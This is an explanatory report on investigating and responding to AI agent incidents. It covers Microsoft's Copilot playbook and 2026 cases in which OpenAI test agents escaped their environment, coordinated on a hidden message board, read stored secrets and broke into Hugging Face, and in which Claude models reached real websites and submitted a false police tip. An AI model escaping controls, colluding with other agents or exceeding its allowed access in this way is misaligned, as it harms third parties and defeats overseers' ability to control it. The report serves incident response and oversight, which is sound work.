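When the provider updates the model, the regulator's job gets harder. The regulator can build a substitute that imitates the original's outputs, but it can't be sure that the two models fail for the same reason. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want providers to issue a verifiable, dated record that links each output to the exact model version, settings and documents used to produce it. There is no standard way to do this yet. In the meantime, a company can save the version name returned with each reply and ask the provider to confirm it in writing.

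The confidence ratings are judgements about an invented case, and they apply mainly to the cause. A company with good tool records may know more about what happened than a provider that never saw the payment. Staeves and colleagues support this distinction, judging that established forensic methods can show which actions an AI system took, but that investigators need new methods to show how training data affected a model. Even with full access, methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are approximate, and a provider investigating itself may have an interest in the result, so an outside expert should be able to check its evidence.

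### Microsoft's playbook for Copilot and Azure AI

In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) published an investigation playbook for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI, its cloud service for building AI applications. Under the playbook, investigators establish the scope first, then the context, and only then interpret warning signals, such as an alert that an employee may have tried a jailbreak (getting a model to ignore its safety rules).

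1. Establish the scope. The investigator finds out who used the assistant, when, and through which service. The search should cover the hours around the alert as well as the flagged request.

2. Add the context. The audit record lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot used. The investigator checks how sensitive they are and whether the employee normally needs them. For the text of the prompt and answer, Microsoft sends investigators to its Activity Explorer. The list of files may also be incomplete for the period of the 2025 logging fault.

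3. Weigh the signals. A positive jailbreak flag indicates a possible attempt, not a confirmed attack, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. The employee may have pasted in a suspicious email to ask whether it was a scam. The lack of a flag proves little either, since the EchoLeak email passed Microsoft's classifier.

4. Examine any agents. The investigator lists which agents are active, what data and outside tools they can use, and whether people can use them without logging in. If they can, it may be impossible to link an action to a named person.

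The playbook also suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, although a heavy user or an automated task can produce as many. For Azure AI, it suggests searching for a credential-theft alert within an hour of someone listing the account's keys or changing a deployment. An attacker could evade this search by waiting two hours, and TechInformed notes that exposed credentials need replacing even if the search finds nothing.

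The order is good because it keeps investigators from explaining the incident from a single alert. But the method needs several Microsoft security products, and someone has to connect them before the incident. For a company that uses other suppliers, the order is more useful than the ready-made searches.

### Whether to contain or preserve first

Microsoft puts containment first, while CoSAI recommends copying evidence before containment. *Control 1.7*, an independent guide to audit logging for financial firms, also puts preservation first when a record-keeping control has failed. Preserving evidence first makes sense when the fault is doing no further damage, since a hasty repair could overwrite the only evidence of what went wrong, but it is poor advice when an agent is still sending out customer data.

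The best stop usually does both jobs:

| Stop | Evidence it keeps | Evidence it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent's process | Its files and working memory | Open connections, which may time out |
| Pause its virtual machine and save the state | The machine's disk and memory at one moment | Activity on other machines |
| Revoke its credentials | Its files and memory, plus a record of later refused requests at many services | Notes or files that a running agent changes in response to the errors |
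| Disconnect its network | Its files and memory | Replies in transit, and logs it was sending elsewhere |
| End the process | Files already on the disk | The conversation or plan, if only memory held it |
| Restart or reinstall the agent | Copies held elsewhere | Temporary files, old logs and possibly everything on the machine |

If the team can suspend the process within seconds, it should do that first, because a running agent may keep going after its key is revoked. The PocketOS agent, for example, started looking for another way in after it hit a credential error. The team should revoke the credentials immediately afterwards, since a sub-agent on another machine may hold the same key. It can then save the memory and copy the logs without the agent changing them.

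Sometimes a team cannot safely pause an agent. Suppose the agent is emailing a different customer's medical file to a stranger every ten seconds, and the only quick control is the server's power switch. Saving 32 gigabytes of memory at 200 megabytes a second would take 160 seconds, during which the agent would expose 16 more customers. The team should cut the power, because nobody can recall the files once they are sent. Doing so erases the agent's working memory, but the mail server still has a record of the messages.

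Taking the copy first is reasonable, however, if the harm is small and reversible, particularly if the team suspects an attacker whose traces exist only in memory. If the agent is giving known customers unearned refunds of €5, one a minute, the same delay costs about €15. Whoever decides should record the time, the harm they expected and the evidence they chose to lose, so that a later investigator does not mistake the gap for tampering.

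This rule is based more on reasoning than on trials. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet evaluated their workflow on a range of real investigations, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage. When a company tests its own methods of stopping an agent, it can at least check which files remain after each one.

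## July to October 2026: incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this without being told to, while looking for the answers to the test. For OpenAI, it was what US agencies call a control incident, because its own agents had defeated the limits it had set. Hugging Face was dealing with an unknown intruder. Each company had part of the evidence, and they did not combine it until 20 July.

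### What each company knew, and when

The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, its shorter account from the same day (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026), and Hugging Face's first public notice (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
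| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of Artifactory, a shared service that supplies agents with software. It takes the service offline, saves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 6 July | A rebuilt service goes online |
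| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 9 to 13 July | The agents prepare and carry out the intrusion |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, closes the way in, rebuilds the affected machines and replaces credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
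| 19 July | An alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face discover that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The accounts differ on some dates. OpenAI's technical report puts the rebuilt service online at 01:16 on 6 July, but the timeline in its shorter account lists the rebuild under 8 July. The earlier date is more credible because it comes with an exact time, and because the later one would mean that OpenAI resumed the tests before finishing the repair. The technical report dates the break-in at Hugging Face from 11 July, while Hugging Face's own reconstruction starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' escape and preparations, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

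The date of the first contact between the companies is also uncertain. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The technical report gives 17 July. Either way, OpenAI was only asking, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July because it had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. If they already had that name at the first contact, mentioning it could have revealed the link three days earlier, while the agents were still active inside OpenAI's systems. A company that finds another organisation's name in its evidence should ask that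 organisation about it, even if the organisation appears to be another victim.

### Where OpenAI's response went wrong

The leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board, although two groups of colleagues did. One group had seen it in late May, about 40 days earlier, and the other had handled the alert of 27 June. Many agents were helping each other get around their limits, but without knowledge of the board, the July incident looked like a break-in at a single service. Before deciding on a cause, a response team should search for every earlier alert about the same system, including those that someone else closed.

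The decision on 27 June is easier to understand, because a hacking test is supposed to produce signs of hacking. Staff who see such signs need a rule based on what is being attacked. They can let an attack on the test's own practice machine continue, but they should stop the test if the attack is on a shared service.

OpenAI's two documents describe the missed warnings differently. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", the wording quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The shorter account says "should" instead of "could", which is fairer because two teams had seen the board.

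OpenAI also resumed the tests before it understood why the agents had gone so far. By 7 July it had closed the route it knew about, removed a shared credential and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But at 00:06 on 8 July the agents got back on the internet through a different flaw, which nobody had known about. OpenAI could have prevented this by keeping the tests off or by watching the first few resumed tests closely.

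Its later analysis found causes that the repair had not addressed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. Leaving them out would have shortened the test by 22% and might have prevented most of the activity. Unauthorised communication had also become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, so the tendency was partly in the model and rebuilding a server could not remove it.

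The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI calls this a side effect, while Willison's timeline lists deleting the messages as one of OpenAI's responses. The difference matters because a team that erases a board by accident has no reason to look for a new one. OpenAI had saved the service's storage before the rebuild, so the evidence may have survived. Reading that copy before restarting the service would have been an easy way to learn that the agents were cooperating. The agents had a new board less than three days after the rebuilt service went online.

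On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords.

These criticisms depend mainly on what OpenAI has disclosed. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the two early warnings, the 5 July response and the delay on 19 July.

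### How Hugging Face analysed 17,600 actions

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and it detected the intrusion by combining several weak signals. It would probably have missed the intrusion if it had looked at each signal separately. According to SANS, the agents' early probes fell below the level at which staff investigate. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one.

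By noze's count, 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions over five days took place on Saturday 11 July and 3,892 on the Sunday, so about two-thirds of the activity fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

At one minute per action, a person would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read the whole log. Hugging Face instead had AI agents reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than days.

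It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Meghnagi and colleagues had recommended arranging such a model in advance. A provider may be willing to exempt a responder from its filters, but SANS warns that responders need a tested model as their fallback and shouldn't rely on an exemption.

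The disclosure does not give an error rate for the analysis. SANS says the log contained long passages of the agents' own commentary and test code that resembled malware, either of which could mislead a model. But OpenAI's separate investigation found the same credentials and outside account, which supports the main findings, though not the reading of every entry. A team that uses this method should still have people check the entries behind each important conclusion, and keep the model away from live systems.

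### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended its automated monitoring to all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The monitors read the model's reasoning text and its tool calls. OpenAI was already using them elsewhere in July, but not on the tests that led to the intrusion.

Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

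If this rule had applied to the alert of 19 July and had paged someone at once, the tests would have stopped by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. The rule would have helped less at the height of the intrusion on 11 July, when the agents acted about once every 11 seconds and could have taken another 160 actions in half an hour.

OpenAI is also deciding who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it, and is building a tool that can halt all tests of one kind or all agents of one type. In July it had to find these tests and agents piecemeal. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything running on the main model's family. It later found another version, which it stopped on 29 July.

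OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved its monitoring, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A better test would use incidents that the people who tuned the monitors had not seen.

### Whether software should stop agents by itself

OpenAI is working on software that ends a test if the people paged do not respond, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. Anthropic already has a narrower version. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

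Speed is the main argument for such a stop, especially at night and on weekends. Its main drawback is false alarms. A simple rule for deciding when to stop is:

Stop if (chance that the alarm is real) × (harm prevented) > cost of a needless stop

Suppose stopping the support desk's agent needlessly costs €200 in staff time, and stopping it in time prevents €10,000 of damage. Stopping it at every alarm then saves money if more than 2% of alarms are real, so it would be worthwhile even if nine out of ten alarms were false.

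Real incidents are rare, though. If the agent handles 20,000 sessions a week and the monitor wrongly stops 0.5% of them, the 100 needless stops cost €20,000 a week. Preventing one real incident every four weeks would save only €2,500 a week. To break even, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.06% or make each stop cheaper.

Making stops cheaper is often easier. Software can block one tool call and hold the session for a person to review, which might cost €10 instead of €200. If the agent tries again, the software can end the session. Shutting down every agent should usually need a person's approval, unless the possible harm is very large or nobody answers. An automatic stop can interrupt a half-finished change, and an attacker who learns what triggers it could halt the service on purpose. Staff therefore need a tested way to restart.

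The software that stops the agents also has to be out of their reach. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

### How many agents to quarantine

When one agent misbehaves, others that shared information with it may do the same. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and refused to take part, but others dropped their objections after another agent told them to go ahead. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left in the shared service. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed it.

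An agent's neighbours, the agents it exchanges messages or files with, are therefore a sensible first group to quarantine, though many of them may have done nothing wrong, like the agents that refused.

Suppose a company runs 270 agents and catches ten of them cheating. These ten have 60 neighbours, which leaves 200 other agents. Assume, purely for illustration, that 40% of the neighbours also cheat but only 2% of the others. That makes 24 more cheats among the neighbours and four among the others:

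| Agents quarantined | Number stopped | Honest agents stopped | Cheating agents still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten known cheats | 10 | 0 | 28 |
| The ten and their neighbours | 70 | 36 | 4 |
| All agents | 270 | 232 | 0 |

The second option looks best, but it may be less effective than it appears in the table. Some of the 200 other agents are probably neighbours of the 24 cheating agents that nobody had caught, so more than 2% of the 200 may cheat. The company should check the quarantined neighbours, then quarantine the neighbours of any that cheated.

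Starting with the neighbours works only if the company knows which agents could read each other's messages, files or memory. If it doesn't, it should first cut the shared channel and then quarantine every agent that could use it. At OpenAI, that would have meant quarantining every agent with access to Artifactory. This would have delayed research, but the delay would have done little harm compared with an intrusion into another company. A support desk with customers waiting has more reason to start with the neighbours.

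An exposed agent may still have the messages it read in its context or memory after it is given a different job. Starting a new session with a checked memory and watching the agent's first tasks is safer than reassignment alone.

### Anthropic's false police tip

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a configuration mistake let Claude models reach the open internet during tests that were supposed to be simulations. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. This kind of search is worth copying because a team can use another company's incident to work out what to look for in its existing logs.

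In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, in which Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says they had minimal real-world impact.

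Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, so the spam filter, rather than any control at Anthropic, kept it from reaching an investigator.

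Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip, including the time Anthropic took to find it and then report it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police criticised the company for leaving them uninformed for months. They also said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

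The criticism is fair even though this tip did no known damage. If an officer had received it, only a prompt warning from Anthropic could have stopped the police from spending time on it or raising a family's hopes. How quickly to notify someone should depend on what they might do with false information, as well as on whether harm has already occurred.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This was a sensible first step because it covers every website at once, needs no agreement about the cause and harms no customers. However, tests without the live internet are less realistic. Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but a model may still misbehave after training, so the access limits should stay until tests show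 that new controls work.

Before restoring access, a company could make its software hold every form until a person approves it, or let agents practise on copies of websites. It could also keep a separate list of every form an agent submits. Checking that list each morning might have exposed the false tip the next day.

### Duties to report AI incidents

Rules on personal-data breaches apply to AI incidents too, but several newer laws require developers to report dangerous behaviour by a model even if no personal data has leaked.

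California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
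- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

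Only the last kind could fit the Hugging Face intrusion. The exception for tests probably would not apply, because OpenAI was testing whether agents could find software flaws, not whether they would escape its controls. It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law intends, or whether the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which is an argument for reporting it.

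If the duty applied, the deadline would depend on the date of discovery. If that date was 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, the report would have been due by 4 August. If it was 5 July, when OpenAI found the takeover of its own service, the report would have been due by 20 July. OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July would not have replaced a report to the state.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that a safety incident has occurred. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to either company's incidents in 2026.

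Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act mostly excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and an internal research model carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not reserve for internal use, played a smaller part. It is therefore doubtful whether Article 55 covered the incident.

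| Rule | Hugging Face intrusion | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Arguable | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Doubtful | No, because it caused no serious harm of the kind the Act lists |

A proposed US law might not close the gap. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty covers only a short list of events, and only when they happen outside structured testing. The intrusion began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

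A company could set itself a stricter rule and promise to tell any outside organisation within 72 hours of discovering that one of its agents has entered that organisation's systems or sent it false information. In the first message, the company need only state what the agent did, when, which records show it, and whom to call. If later findings change the account, the company should publish a dated correction, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends, so that the recipient can see which of its own decisions relied on the earlier version.
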